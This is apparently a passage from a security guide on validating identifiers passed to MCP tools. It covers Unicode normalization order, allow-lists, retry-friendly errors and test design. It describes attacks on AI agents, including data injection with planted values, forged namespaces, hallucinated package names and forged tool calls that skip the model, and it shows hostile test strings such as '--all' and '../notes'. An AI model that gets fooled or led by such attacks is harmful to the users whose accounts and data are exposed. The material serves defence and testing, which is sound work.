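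Model providers set and enforce tighter limits. In *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports that OpenAI's interface accepts only names matching `^[a-zA-Z0-9_-]+$`, which excludes the dot. Another posted the error they received for a 66-character name, which gave the maximum length as 64. Anthropic's documentation in 2025 gave the same allowed characters and maximum length. Both companies would reject `admin.tools.list`, which the MCP specification lists as an example of a valid name.

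A client that connects such a tool to one of these models has to rename it, which can give two tools the same name. If the client replaces dots with underscores, `admin.list` and `admin_list` both become `admin_list`. If it cuts names off at 64 characters, two longer names that share their first 64 characters become identical. The specification suggests that clients combining several servers prefix each tool's name with a server identifier. The client should assign these identifiers itself, because two servers can report the same server name. Unique prefixes prevent collisions between servers but use up some of the 64 characters.

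SEP-986 lists no security implications, which is fair for the format itself. But if two tools end up with the same name after renaming, the model's call could go to the wrong one, perhaps a tool that deletes instead of one that lists. The client should keep a table that links each shortened name to one server and one original name, and refuse to load a tool whose new name is already in the table. Server authors can spare clients this work by choosing names without dots that are short enough to fit within 64 characters even with a prefix.

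## Putting the checks in the right order

A server can run every check a name needs and still accept a dangerous name if it runs the checks in the wrong order. If it looks for semicolons and then applies NFKC, a fullwidth semicolon passes the check and then becomes an ordinary one. The general rule in MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, is to decode the input and convert it to the application's internal form before validating it, and never to decode it twice.

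### A validator for machine names

The following pseudocode restarts a workspace. `reject` stops the function and returns an error to the model.

```python
def restart_workspace(body, caller):
    # caller comes from the login, never from the model's arguments.

    # 1. Parse once, and use only the result from here on.
    if len(body) > 100_000:
        reject("request is too large")
    call = parse_json(body, duplicate_keys="error")
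    name = call["params"]["arguments"].get("workspace")

    # 2. Check the type, then the length.
    if not isinstance(name, str):
        reject("workspace must be text")
    if not 1 <= len(name) <= 32:
        reject("workspace must have 1 to 32 characters")

    # 3. Reject forbidden classes: spaces, controls, all non-ASCII.
    for position, c in enumerate(name, start=1):
        if not "!" <= c <= "~":
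            reject(f"character {position} is U+{ord(c):04X}")

    # 4. Normalize: nothing to do, because ASCII text never changes.

    # 5. Match the whole name against the allow-list.
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[a-z0-9][a-z0-9-]{0,31}", name):
        reject("use lowercase letters, digits and hyphens")

    # 6. Look the name up.
    record = workspaces.find(name)

    # 7. Check that this caller may restart this workspace.
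    if record is None or not may_restart(caller, record):
        reject("no such workspace in your account")

    # 8. Encode for the sink: here, a list of arguments and no shell.
    subprocess.run(["wsctl", "restart", "--", record.name])
```

An MCP library usually does the parsing, so the tool's own code usually starts at step 2. Step 3 adds no safety here, since step 5 refuses the same characters, but it lets the error identify the exact character. Step 8 uses `record.name`, the company's own copy of the name, instead of the model's string, so if a bug in an earlier step lets a variant through, `wsctl` still receives the name of a real workspace that the caller may restart.

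### A validator for names in any language

Suppose customers can also give each workspace a label in their own language, such as `テスト` or `Отчёт Q3`, and the assistant can use the label to find the workspace. Steps 2 to 5 then need more work:

```python
EXCEPTIONS = {" ", "-", "·", ZWNJ, ZWJ}   # ZWNJ and ZWJ are the joiners

def permitted(c):
    in_syntax = category(c)[0] in "LM" or category(c) == "Nd"
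    return (in_syntax and identifier_status(c) == "Allowed") or c in EXCEPTIONS

def clean_label(text):
    # 2. Check the type and length before doing any slow work.
    if not isinstance(text, str) or not 1 <= len(text) <= 60:
        reject("label must be text of 1 to 60 characters")

    # 3. Reject forbidden classes in the text as it arrived.
    for position, c in enumerate(text, start=1):
        hidden = default_ignorable(c) and c not in {ZWNJ, ZWJ}
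        control = category(c) in {"Cc", "Cs", "Co", "Cn", "Zl", "Zp"}
        if hidden or control or bidi_control(c):
            reject(f"character {position} is U+{ord(c):04X}")

    # 4. Normalize once, then check the length again.
    label = normalize("NFC", text)
    if len(label) > 60:
        reject("label is too long")

    # 5. Check every character, then the rules for whole words.
    if not all(permitted(c) for c in label):
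        reject("label contains a character that is not permitted")
    if category(label[0])[0] not in "LN" or label.endswith(" "):
        reject("label must start with a letter or digit, and not end in a space")
    if not joiners_in_context(label) or mixes_digit_systems(label):
        reject("label has a misplaced joiner or mixed digits")
    for word in re.split("[ -]", label):
        if restriction_level(word, extra=EXCEPTIONS) > 4:
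            reject("a word in the label mixes scripts")
    return label

def restart_by_label(text, caller):
    label = clean_label(text)
    # 6 and 7. Search only in the caller's own account.
    record = workspaces.find(account=caller.account, label=label)
    if record is None or not may_restart(caller, record):
        reject("no such workspace in your account")
    # 8. The sink receives the ASCII name and never sees the label.
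    subprocess.run(["wsctl", "restart", "--", record.name])
```

The function `permitted` follows a formula from Davis and Suignard:

C′ = (C ∩ Allowed) ∪ Exception

C contains the characters the application's syntax supports, here letters, marks and digits. Allowed is the UTS 39 identifier profile, and Exception contains any characters the application adds, such as the middle dot required for Catalan. The profile alone would be too permissive because it includes the apostrophe, which shells and databases treat as a quotation mark.

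The script test applies to each word separately because a test of the whole label would reject `Отчёт Q3`, which mixes Cyrillic and Latin. A single word that mixes the two still fails. When a customer creates a label, the server should call the same `clean_label` function and then compare the new label's skeleton with those of existing labels.

The profile can change with each version of Unicode, so an upgrade may cause the validator to reject a label a customer has used for years. Davis and Suignard suggest that an application can apply the list only to new identifiers. The company could keep a record of older labels and continue to accept exact matches.

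A file tool can't replace the user's text with an ASCII name. On Linux, a file name on disk may also be in NFD, and a search for the NFC spelling won't find it. The tool can list the folder, compare the normalized names, and open the matching file using its spelling on disk.

### What goes wrong when a step moves

Decoding a name after checking it can produce a name that the check would have refused. In a URL, a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits stand for one character, and `%25` stands for the percent sign itself. Suppose a file tool refuses names that contain `..` and receives `%252e%252e%252fnotes`. Decoding it once gives `%2e%2e%2fnotes`, which passes the check, and decoding it again gives `../notes`. Parsing the JSON again after the check is also risky, because another parser may keep a different value for a duplicate key than the one that was checked.

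If the length limit comes last, a server might normalize several megabytes of text before refusing it. But an early limit isn't enough for labels, because NFC can make text longer. It turns the Hindi letter क़ (U+0958) into two code points, so a label of 60 such letters is 120 code points long after step 4.

Step 3 has to run on the original text because some conversions delete characters. NFKC_Casefold, a Unicode conversion for case-insensitive comparison, removes default-ignorable characters such as the zero-width space. If it ran first, `acme-prod` with a zero-width space in it would become plain `acme-prod`. The server would then accept a name that a gateway's block-list had failed to match.

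The allow-list check has to come after normalization and any other conversion. MITRE's example is a Java program that accepts a path if it starts with `/safe_dir/` and then resolves it. The path `/safe_dir/../` passes the check and resolves to `/`, the root directory. The Python guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a Unicode version, in which NFKC turns the one dot leader (U+2024) and the fullwidth solidus into `.` and `/`. The guide's corrected code normalizes first, but it then searches for the pattern `./`, in which the dot matches any character, so it would report `notes/today.txt` as an attack. The guide recommends allow-lists over lists of forbidden text.

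If the lookup ran before the allow-list check, every component involved in the lookup would receive an unchecked string. For example, a server may first query a cache such as memcached, whose text protocol puts each command on its own line. A newline in the name could then start another command.

The permission check should come after the lookup because permission applies to a workspace rather than the spelling of its label. MySQL ignores case and accents by default, so a search for the label `cafe` can find `Café`. Suppose only managers may restart `Café`, and the server compares the model's text with a list of restricted labels before the lookup. The server finds no entry for `cafe`, allows the call, and restarts `Café`.

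Encoding comes last because each sink needs a different form. If the server percent-encodes `café notes` for a URL before step 5, the allow-list rejects the result, `caf%C3%A9%20notes`. A programmer might then add the percent sign to the allow-list, which would also admit names that are dangerous once another component decodes them.

### Reject, strip or repair

When a name fails a check, the server can reject it, strip out the forbidden characters, or repair it by substituting permitted ones:

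| Input | Reject | Strip | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `acme-prod` and a newline | Error | `acme-prod` | `acme-prod` |
| `acme_prod` | Error | `acmeprod` | `acme-prod` |
| `аcme-prod`, with Cyrillic а | Error | `cme-prod` | `acme-prod` |
| A zero-width space and `--all` | Error | `--all` | `--all` |

Stripping works for the stray newline, but `acmeprod` and `cme-prod` could be different workspaces. The string with `--all` becomes dangerous only after stripping:

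```python
name = "\u200b--all"
name.startswith("-")          # False
name.replace("\u200b", "")    # '--all'
```

If the zero-width space stayed in place, `wsctl` would look for a workspace of that name and find none. But a server that checks for a leading hyphen before stripping invisible characters sends `--all`. `wsctl` then restarts every customer's servers, unless the command includes the `--` marker.

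MITRE's catalogue lists this kind of fault as *CWE-182*, "Collapse of Data into Unsafe Value". Converting text to another encoding can have the same effect. In an example from OpenSSF, a Chinese character inside a web page tag makes the tag harmless until conversion to ASCII drops the character and leaves a working `<script>` tag.

Checking again after stripping would catch `--all`. If the code strips a sequence of characters, it also has to repeat the stripping until nothing changes, because a single pass that removes `../` from `....//notes` leaves `../notes`.

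Amazon's cloud division, AWS, repaired one such filter twice. Its toolkit for building agents has a function, `install_packages`, that passes package names to Python's installer, pip. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), the function relied on an incomplete block-list, so a crafted name could add pip options, including one that fetches packages from an attacker's server. AWS published a fix in June, but crafted names could still run commands, and five weeks later it announced a second fix in *CVE-2026-16796* (2026). AWS told developers who could not upgrade to keep model-generated input away from the function or check names against the strict naming rules of PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

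Rejecting an identifier is less disruptive when a model wrote it than when a person typed it into a form, because the model can use the error message to try again, usually within seconds. Rejection also leaves evidence in the log that something was wrong. Repair makes sense when two spellings are the same text by definition, as with NFC, provided that it happens before the allow-list check and every later step uses the result. Changing `acme_prod` to `acme-prod`, however, requires guessing what the user wanted.

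### Errors that help the model retry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two kinds of error. A protocol error concerns the structure of the request. A tool execution error is an ordinary tool result with `isError` set to true. MCP classes failed input checks as tool execution errors because a model can often correct them. Clients should pass tool execution errors to the model, but they may withhold protocol errors. If a validator reports its failures as protocol errors, the model may therefore get no explanation.

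For `acme-prod` with a trailing newline, the main part of the reply could be:

```json
{
  "isError": true,
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Argument workspace refused: character 10 is U+000A. Use 1 to 32 lowercase letters, digits or hyphens, starting with a letter or digit. Call list_workspaces for valid names. Log reference 4821."
  }]
}
```

The error message shows which argument failed, where the problem is, what the rule requires and how to find a correct name. It includes the code point because the model may not detect an invisible character in its own output.

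The reply does not repeat the refused value, because an attacker may have written it, and echoing it would put the attacker's text back into the model's context as output from a trusted tool. The length limit doesn't prevent this, since a value may be refused because it contains a whole paragraph. An echoed escape sequence could also reach a terminal. The reply can give a position and a code point, which are too short to carry an instruction. The server can log the value in escaped form under the reference number in the reply.

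Requests for a missing workspace and for another customer's workspace should produce the same error. Otherwise, anyone with an account could find out which names other customers use. If a handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3` is unknown or has expired, the error should make that clear so that the model can create a new one.

Some models will keep guessing, as they did with the language code for Komi-Zyrian. After three refusals, the error message can include an instruction to ask the user. MCP also requires servers to limit how often a client can call a tool.

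### Well-formed names for the wrong thing

If the user means `acme-prod` and the model writes `acme-test`, every character check passes, and so does the lookup if both workspaces exist. The permission check at least limits the damage to workspaces the user controls, but only if the model can't choose which account the check uses.

Three tools in Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source kit for building agents, lacked that protection. They stored the agents' memories in a shared database and separated customers only by a `namespace` field, which the model filled in. As AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) explains, a crafted prompt could make the model write another customer's namespace. The attacker could then read, change or delete that customer's memories, or add false ones. A forged namespace contains only ordinary characters, so a pattern would not have caught it. AWS fixed the tools in version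 0.8.3 and advised developers on older versions to tie each request to one fixed namespace. The hosting company can avoid the problem by taking the account from the login, as `caller` does, and leaving it out of the tool's schema.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance that having a handle does not itself grant access applies to servers with a login. On a server without a login, anyone who has the handle can use it, so MCP recommends a long random value, such as a UUID, with a limited lifetime. Handles should also have no visible structure, since a model or an attacker that sees `basket-1042` can easily try `basket-1043`.

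A permission check doesn't help if the attacker picks a value the user is allowed to use. *SPA* (2026) points out that an agent can follow the user's plan exactly, read no malicious instructions, and still send money to an attacker's bank account if it picks up the wrong account number.

Choi, Kim and colleagues studied planted values of this kind in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026). The attacker writes text that a model mistakes for trusted data from a tool, such as the ID of a button or the author of a comment. The model continues with the user's task but uses the false value. The attack worked on all six models tested, in 31% to 43% of trials with JSON data and 33% to 100% with web pages. Against an agent running GPT-5.2 with several defences, planted data succeeded up to 50% of the time, compared with at most 0.7% for ordinary injected instructions.

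Removing punctuation from untrusted text reduced the attack's success rate to 3% or less on JSON, but it also removed parts of URLs and file paths. The models then answered only 68–72% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 81–85% before. Adding random tags to field names worked just as well in that test and reduced accuracy less. In the agent, the tags cut the attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7%, while ordinary task completion fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%. Random IDs stop working if the attacker learns them. On web pages, attacks again succeeded 60–100% of the time when the attacker guessed correctly. Strictly tracking where each value came from blocked every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks.

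The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In July 2026, Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack but had not informed the team of any fix.

A validator cannot determine where the model found a name, but the server can look up important facts itself. If a restart needs the owner's approval, the server should read the approval from its own database rather than from an argument such as `approved_by`.

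### Invented package names

A lookup gives little protection if outsiders can add names to the list. Anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or on npm, its counterpart for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register it and wait for someone to install the package, which is called slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the package names in their code against both registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were of packages that did not exist. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several AI companies. Of these names, 54 are a single edit away from the name of a real package. The models were run in April 2026 and could not search the registries, so agents that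 can search them may invent fewer names.

Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own computer. Half of the names the models invented already existed on PyPI, as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Churilov counted a name as invented only if no package had it when the model wrote it, so his rates leave out such names and understate how often models suggest packages without good reason.

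A check that a package exists would pass half of the invented names in *Names Can Hurt*. A tool that installs packages should instead check names against a list that only its owner can change. In its June bulletin, AWS recommended a fixed list of approved names in the application's code for `install_packages`. Workspace names raise a similar problem because any customer can create one, so a lookup is safest if it searches only the caller's account.

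### Asking the model to refuse unsafe values

A developer who cannot change a server's code can still change what the model reads about its tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* found security guidance in only 7% of 1,856 tool descriptions. Its defence, SpellSmith, adds such guidance in three steps:

1. It uses the tool's name, description and schema to estimate what harm the tool could do and which arguments could cause it.
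2. It rewrites the description to include those risks, the arguments concerned and the kinds of request to refuse.
3. Before each call, it asks the model to compare the call with the user's request and the warning, and to refuse or revise anything unsafe.

The researchers wrote 792 malicious prompts for 130 tools on 45 servers and tested them on GPT-4o. This table gives the share of prompts that succeeded at least once:

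| Warning in the description | Without the review in step 3 | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| General warning | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.75% | 0.51% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 9.09% | 0.13% |

The lowest figure, 0.13%, is one prompt out of 792. Most of the improvement comes from the review, which alone cuts the number of successful prompts from 506 to 25.

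A warning about the wrong flaw worked better than an accurate general one, which suggests that the warnings work partly by making the model more cautious about everything. That caution may also lead it to refuse legitimate calls. The paper reports no test with harmless requests, and a model that refused every call would score 0%, the best possible result. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the results may not carry over to current models.

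Warnings are still worth adding, especially to a server that nobody is going to repair. They take little effort to add, and a model given the rules for `workspace` will probably send fewer bad values. But they work only if they are in the model's context before it makes the call.

### Calls that skip the model

In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, founders of the company Stealth, presented CoreBreak, a set of flaws in agent software from Amazon, Google and Vercel. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model never ran in several of the attacks. A warning in a prompt or tool description could not have affected those attacks.

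Amazon's flaw was in AgentCore, a service that runs agents for developers. If the last message in a request contained a block formatted as a tool call, the service could run that tool without going through the model. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), an attacker needed a login and could reach only the tools the developer had set up. AWS now rejects such blocks when they come from the caller.

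Google's Agent Development Kit lets developers require a person's confirmation before a tool runs. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail*, an attacker who could alter the session's history could forge that confirmation, because the software did not compare the confirmed arguments with those of the original call. Google added that comparison in version 2.5.0.

To exploit Vercel's flaw, an attacker needed malicious code already running inside the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment. The program that passed calls out of the sandbox trusted any process whose command line contained the path of an approved script. It now requires a one-time authorization that matches a tool name and input from the model's actual output. The public advisories don't address whether anyone exploited these flaws before the companies fixed them.

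The open-source Strands code still had a shortcut like AgentCore's on 5 August. AWS regards this as the developer's responsibility, and Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* advises developers to build the message history only from their application's data. It also provides code for developers who must accept history from a caller, which strips tool calls from the end of that history. The code has to loop because removing one message can leave another tool call at the end, just as removing `../` from `....//notes` leaves `../notes`.

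A validator inside the tool still runs when a forged call skips the model. It refuses `--all`, but it accepts `acme-prod` if the call uses an account that is allowed to restart that workspace. If a restart needs a person's approval, the server should ask for it between steps 7 and 8 and show `record.name`, so that the person approves the workspace the tool will restart. The approval should be valid only once, and only for that caller, tool and workspace.

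## Testing the validator

One wrong character in a validator's pattern can let a newline through, and ordinary use won't reveal the mistake because legitimate names still pass. So tests have to include names that no honest user would send. In the examples below, `accepts(name)` runs steps 2 to 5 of the `workspace` validator (type, length, forbidden characters and pattern) and returns true or false.

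### A table of cases

A simple first test is to insert one character from each class into `acme-prod` before the first letter, before the hyphen and after the last letter.

| Class | Inserted character | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | `7` | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Hyphen | `-` | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Capital letter | `A` | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Confusable | `\u0430`, Cyrillic а | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
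| Changes under NFKC | `\uff41`, fullwidth a | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Changes when lowercased | `\u212a`, Kelvin sign | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Combining mark | `\u0301`, acute accent | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Default-ignorable | `\u200b`, zero-width space | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Default-ignorable above U+FFFF | `\U000e0061`, tag letter a | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Bidirectional control | `\u202e`, right-to-left override | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
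| Space | `\x20` | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Control character | `\n`, newline | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Control character | `\x00`, null | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Line break outside ASCII | `\u2028`, line separator | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Shell metacharacter | `;` | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Path separator | `/` | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The position of the forbidden character matters because different mistakes let it through in different places. A regex search without a caret accepts `;acme-prod`, and one without a dollar sign accepts `acme-prod;`. A Python search with both still accepts a newline, but only at the end. If someone adds a call to `strip` before the check, the validator accepts a space at either end and rejects it only in the middle.

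The test file should write these characters as escapes. An editor may remove trailing spaces or convert text to NFC when it saves a file, and a reviewer can't see whether the first letter of `аcme-prod` is Cyrillic. With pytest, a common testing library for Python, the 14 rows that always expect a refusal become 42 tests:

```python
import pytest

REFUSED = ["A", "\u0430", "\uff41", "\u212a", "\u0301", "\u200b", "\U000e0061",
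           "\u202e", "\x20", "\n", "\x00", "\u2028", ";", "/"]

@pytest.mark.parametrize("char", REFUSED, ids=ascii)
@pytest.mark.parametrize("place", ["{}acme-prod", "acme{}-prod", "acme-prod{}"])
def test_refused(char, place):
    assert not accepts(place.format(char))
```

A few cases don't fit the grid:

- Legitimate names that must pass: `acme-prod`, `a`, `7`, `007`, `null`, and 32 copies of the letter a.
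- Strings of the wrong length: the empty string and 33 copies of the letter a.
- Values of the wrong type: `None`, `42`, and a list containing `acme-prod`.

Each bad name in the tests should break only one rule. The name `-acme;` breaks two, so if somebody deleted either the rule against leading hyphens or the rule against semicolons, the validator would still refuse the name and the test would still pass.

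Testing one character per class is enough for an allow-list, which treats everything outside the list alike, but not for code that lists forbidden characters one by one. Longshore's *The Unicode Layer Your Validator Can't See* describes a scanner that looks for hidden characters in the files of a plugin marketplace. Its eight tests use six sample files, including two that must pass, one clean and one starting with a legitimate byte order mark. The scanner catches the direction override in one of the other files. But its list of direction controls leaves out the three direction marks (U+061C, U+200E and U+200F), and no list in the published code contains the variation selectors. A test for each character would have exposed these gaps.

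Tests should also check what the validator reports. Longshore writes that the log shows a Cyrillic а in an install command as `p<U+0430>ckage`. But the article's function escapes only control characters and certain invisible ones, so it would leave the Cyrillic letter unchanged and the log line would look normal.

### Properties instead of examples

A table of test cases covers only the cases its author thought of. In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a library generates inputs to find one that breaks it. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library for this, also shrinks a failing input, meaning it searches for a shorter or simpler string that fails in the same way.

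Three useful properties of `workspace` fit in one test, where `names()` is the generator of inputs:

```python
import unicodedata
from hypothesis import given

PERMITTED = "abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz0123456789-"

@given(names())
def test_accepted_names(name):
    if accepts(name):
        assert set(name) <= set(PERMITTED)
        for form in ("NFC", "NFD", "NFKC", "NFKD"):
            assert unicodedata.normalize(form, name) == name
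        assert value_seen_by_sink(name) == name
```

The first assertion checks that an accepted name contains only permitted characters. It uses a set of characters instead of a regular expression, so an anchor mistake can't affect both the validator and its test.

The second property is that normalization leaves an accepted name unchanged. A validator for labels in any language can't satisfy this for NFD, which splits accented letters, but its output should still be unchanged by NFC and NFKC.

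The third is that the validator and the sink read the same value. `value_seen_by_sink` runs the real calling code but replaces `wsctl` with a small program that records its arguments. If the company also writes the name into a YAML configuration file without quotation marks, a second version of the function can read it back from there. That version would fail on the legitimate names `007` and `null`, which many YAML parsers read as the number 7 and as no value. The recording program would record `--all` as an argument, while the real `wsctl` would treat it as an option, so the replacement should use the same option parser as the original.

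A validator that refused everything would pass all three assertions, since they apply only to accepted names. The company therefore also needs to test that `accepts` returns true for every string of 1 to 32 permitted characters that doesn't start with a hyphen.

### Why random characters rarely find anything

Unicode has 1,114,112 code points. Leaving out the 2,048 surrogates gives 1,112,064 scalar values. If a generator picks 1,000 of these uniformly at random, the chance that a given character, such as the newline, appears at least once is:

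1 − (1 − 1/1,112,064)^1000 ≈ 0.09%

A test that draws characters uniformly at random from all of Unicode would need about 771,000 draws for an even chance of producing a newline. Even then, the newline would almost certainly sit among other characters that the validator rejects, so the test would not reveal a misplaced regex anchor.

Uniform draws are worse for properties that begin with `if accepts(name)`. Only 37 scalar values can appear in a workspace name, so the chance that nine random ones form a valid name is about 1 in 2 × 10^40. The assertions never run, and the test passes whatever the validator does. A test can catch this by counting the names accepted and failing if there are too few.

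Hypothesis favours common characters by default, which helps, but a general-purpose bias can't reflect which characters matter to a particular sink. The generator can instead start from permitted characters and often add one forbidden character:

```python
from hypothesis import strategies as st

@st.composite
def names(draw):
    base = draw(st.text(PERMITTED, min_size=1, max_size=31))
    if draw(st.booleans()):
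        return base
    char = draw(st.sampled_from(REFUSED))
    at = draw(st.sampled_from([0, len(base) // 2, len(base)]))
    return base[:at] + char + base[at:]
```

If the library samples evenly, half the names receive a forbidden character, one in 14 of those characters is a newline, and a third of those newlines go at the end. One name in 84 therefore ends with an added newline, or about 12 in a run of 1,000. Hypothesis runs each test on only 100 inputs by default, so the programmer has to raise `max_examples` to reach 1,000.

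For a single inserted character, the test doesn't need chance at all. A computer can try every code point in all three positions, about 3.3 million strings, usually in well under a minute:

```python
import sys

def test_every_character():
    every = [chr(n) for n in range(sys.maxunicode + 1)]
    start  = {c for c in every if accepts(c + "acme-prod")}
    middle = {c for c in every if accepts("acme" + c + "-prod")}
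    end    = {c for c in every if accepts("acme-prod" + c)}
    assert start == set(PERMITTED) - {"-"}
    assert middle == end == set(PERMITTED)
```

This test finds a misplaced range in square brackets, a shorthand that admits non-ASCII digits, and the extra letters that case-insensitive matching lets in. It can't cover every pair of characters, because there are more than 1.2 trillion pairs, so random generation is still the practical way to look for faults that need a combination, such as a letter and an accent that NFC merges, or two dots in a path.

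### Running the same names through several engines

Differential testing gives the same inputs to two or more programs and reports every input for which their results differ. It doesn't require a table of expected results, so it is a good way to find differences between regular expression engines or between JSON parsers. The hosting company could use it to compare the JavaScript client with the Python server, since the client may check a name against the pattern in the tool's schema before the server checks it again.

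The test can store its strings in a JSON file with every non-ASCII character escaped. Each program reads the file and prints the positions of the strings it accepted, such as 0, 4 and 17, and a script compares the lists. If the programs printed the strings themselves, printing could alter a newline or an unpaired surrogate, and the script would report differences that the printing had caused.

If the client accepts a name that the server refuses, the user gets an avoidable error. The opposite disagreement may be a security hole, because a forged call can bypass the client and send the server a name that only the client would refuse.

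Differential testing supplements the table of cases but can't replace it, because it misses errors that both programs share. If the company copies the same faulty range, such as `[A-z]`, into both programs, they will agree on every input.

### Breaking the validator on purpose

Passing tests may mean that the code is right or that the tests are weak. Mutation testing distinguishes the two by making one small change to the code, such as removing an anchor, and running the tests again. If none fails, the change has survived. Stryker, a mutation testing tool for JavaScript, can remove anchors from regular expressions automatically. For a validator as short as `restart_workspace`, a programmer can also make the changes by hand:

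| Change to `restart_workspace` | Test that fails |
|---|---|
| Replace `fullmatch` with `match` | `acme-prod;` |
| Allow a hyphen as the first character | `-acme-prod` |
| Replace `fullmatch` with a search using `^` and `$` | None |
| Delete step 3, which refuses non-ASCII and control characters | Only a test of the error message |
| Delete the length check in step 2 | Only a test of the error message |
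| Delete the permission check | A request for another customer's workspace |
| Pass `name` to `wsctl` instead of `record.name` | Only a test in which the lookup returns a different spelling |
| Delete the `--` marker | Only a test of the recorded arguments |

The third change survives because it only lets in a trailing newline, which step 3 has already refused. The validator is still safe, but a later programmer may delete step 3 as a duplicate of the pattern check, and the newline would then get through. To guard against this, the company can put the pattern check in its own function and run the table of cases on that function as well as on the whole validator.

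The last two changes also remove a second line of defence. A test that checks only whether the validator accepts a name will still pass without it, because the first defence still works. A test of the second defence has to check its effect directly, for example by checking the exact list of arguments that reaches `wsctl`.

One change to try on the label validator is deleting its second length check. A label of 31 copies of `\u0958` then gets through, although NFC expands it to 62 code points and the limit is 60. A test table that checks the limit only with Latin letters would not detect the deletion.

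### A public set of 140 cases

A team that accepts names in many scripts will struggle to write enough cases by hand. When paultendo surveyed twelve systems that detect lookalikes, each had its own test inputs and none shared a dataset. paultendo then published confusable-bench, a JSON file of 140 labelled cases, of which 120 are malicious and 20 benign. Each case has an input, the name it might imitate, a label, a category and a threat class:

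| Threat class | Contents | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Composability | The characters that NFKC and the confusables table map differently | 31 |
| Impersonation and evasion | Letters from other scripts; invisible characters, direction controls and misused combining marks | 89 |
| Benign | Legitimate Unicode names | 20 |

The file works with any validator, and a team can use it to measure recall (the share of malicious names that the validator refuses) and precision (the share of refusals that are correct). It would be of little use for testing the `workspace` validator, which refuses all non-ASCII text, but it suits the label validator much better.

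paultendo built the benchmark while developing namespace-guard, a free library for checking names, so its cases probably reflect the attacks that the library was designed to stop. The 31 composability cases, which come from paultendo's earlier comparison, make up 26% of the malicious ones, but the single rule against characters that NFKC would change catches them all. The article that introduces the benchmark gives no scores for the twelve systems or for namespace-guard, so it provides no evidence that one is better than another.

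The documentation for *namespace-guard* (paultendo, 2026) also overstates what is new. It lists the Cyrillic letter І and the Greek letter Ι among lookalikes that no other library detects, on the grounds that existing standards cover only resemblances to Latin. The Unicode Consortium's table gives both letters the prototype l, so the ordinary skeleton test matches them.

Accuracy on the benchmark is misleading because 120 of its 140 cases are malicious, so a validator that refuses everything scores 86%. Precision is misleading too. Suppose a label validator refuses 114 of the 120 malicious names and 2 of the 20 benign ones. Its precision is 114 out of 116, or 98%. An example command on paultendo's *namespace-guard* page assumes that only 5% of real names are malicious. At that rate, the validator would refuse about 48 of the 50 malicious names in every 1,000, and 95 of the 950 benign ones.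 Two thirds of its refusals would then affect honest users.

The library can also set its thresholds from labelled data, given the relative weight of each kind of error. Thresholds set using these 140 cases will perform better on those cases than in use, so a team should hold back some cases for the final measurement.

With only 20 benign cases, even a perfect result says little about false rejects. If a validator wrongly refuses a share p of legitimate names, the chance that it accepts 20 random ones in a row is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

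p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

| Legitimate names tested, none refused | Highest compatible rate of false rejects |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These figures assume a random sample of the names that real users choose, and a hand-picked set of 20 is not random. A company with existing customers can do better by running a new validator over all their labels and reading every refusal. Longshore similarly ran a scanner over 4,776 files. It found no tag characters or direction controls and gave eight lesser warnings, all about one file whose author had used zero-width spaces to fix a display problem. Tag characters and direction controls blocked a change from the first day, but Longshore let the lesser problems trigger only warnings until someone could clean up that file.

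There is no similar calculation for false accepts. An attacker doesn't pick names at random, and one name that gets through is enough.

### When the Unicode data changes

A label validator's behaviour can change even if its code doesn't, because the confusables table and the identifier profile change between Unicode versions. Davis and Suignard also warn that the order of the lines in a file can change even when the data don't, so a text comparison of two versions can show differences when the data are the same.

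A regression test compares the validator's results before and after an upgrade:

1. Record the current Unicode version, the set of characters the validator permits, and the skeleton of every stored label.
2. Upgrade the library or data file in a test environment.
3. Produce the same records again and list the differences.
4. Have a person approve each difference before the upgrade reaches customers.

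A newly permitted character may need a row in the table of test cases. If a character is newly refused, Davis and Suignard allow an application to keep its old status so that existing labels still work. If a skeleton changes, the stored skeletons need to be rebuilt.

Two characters are good inputs for testing the move from Unicode 17.0 to 18.0. The skeleton of `\u0151`, the Hungarian ő, should change, and that of `\u212a`, the Kelvin sign, should stay the same. If the Kelvin sign's skeleton changes, the library is probably skipping the conversion to NFD.

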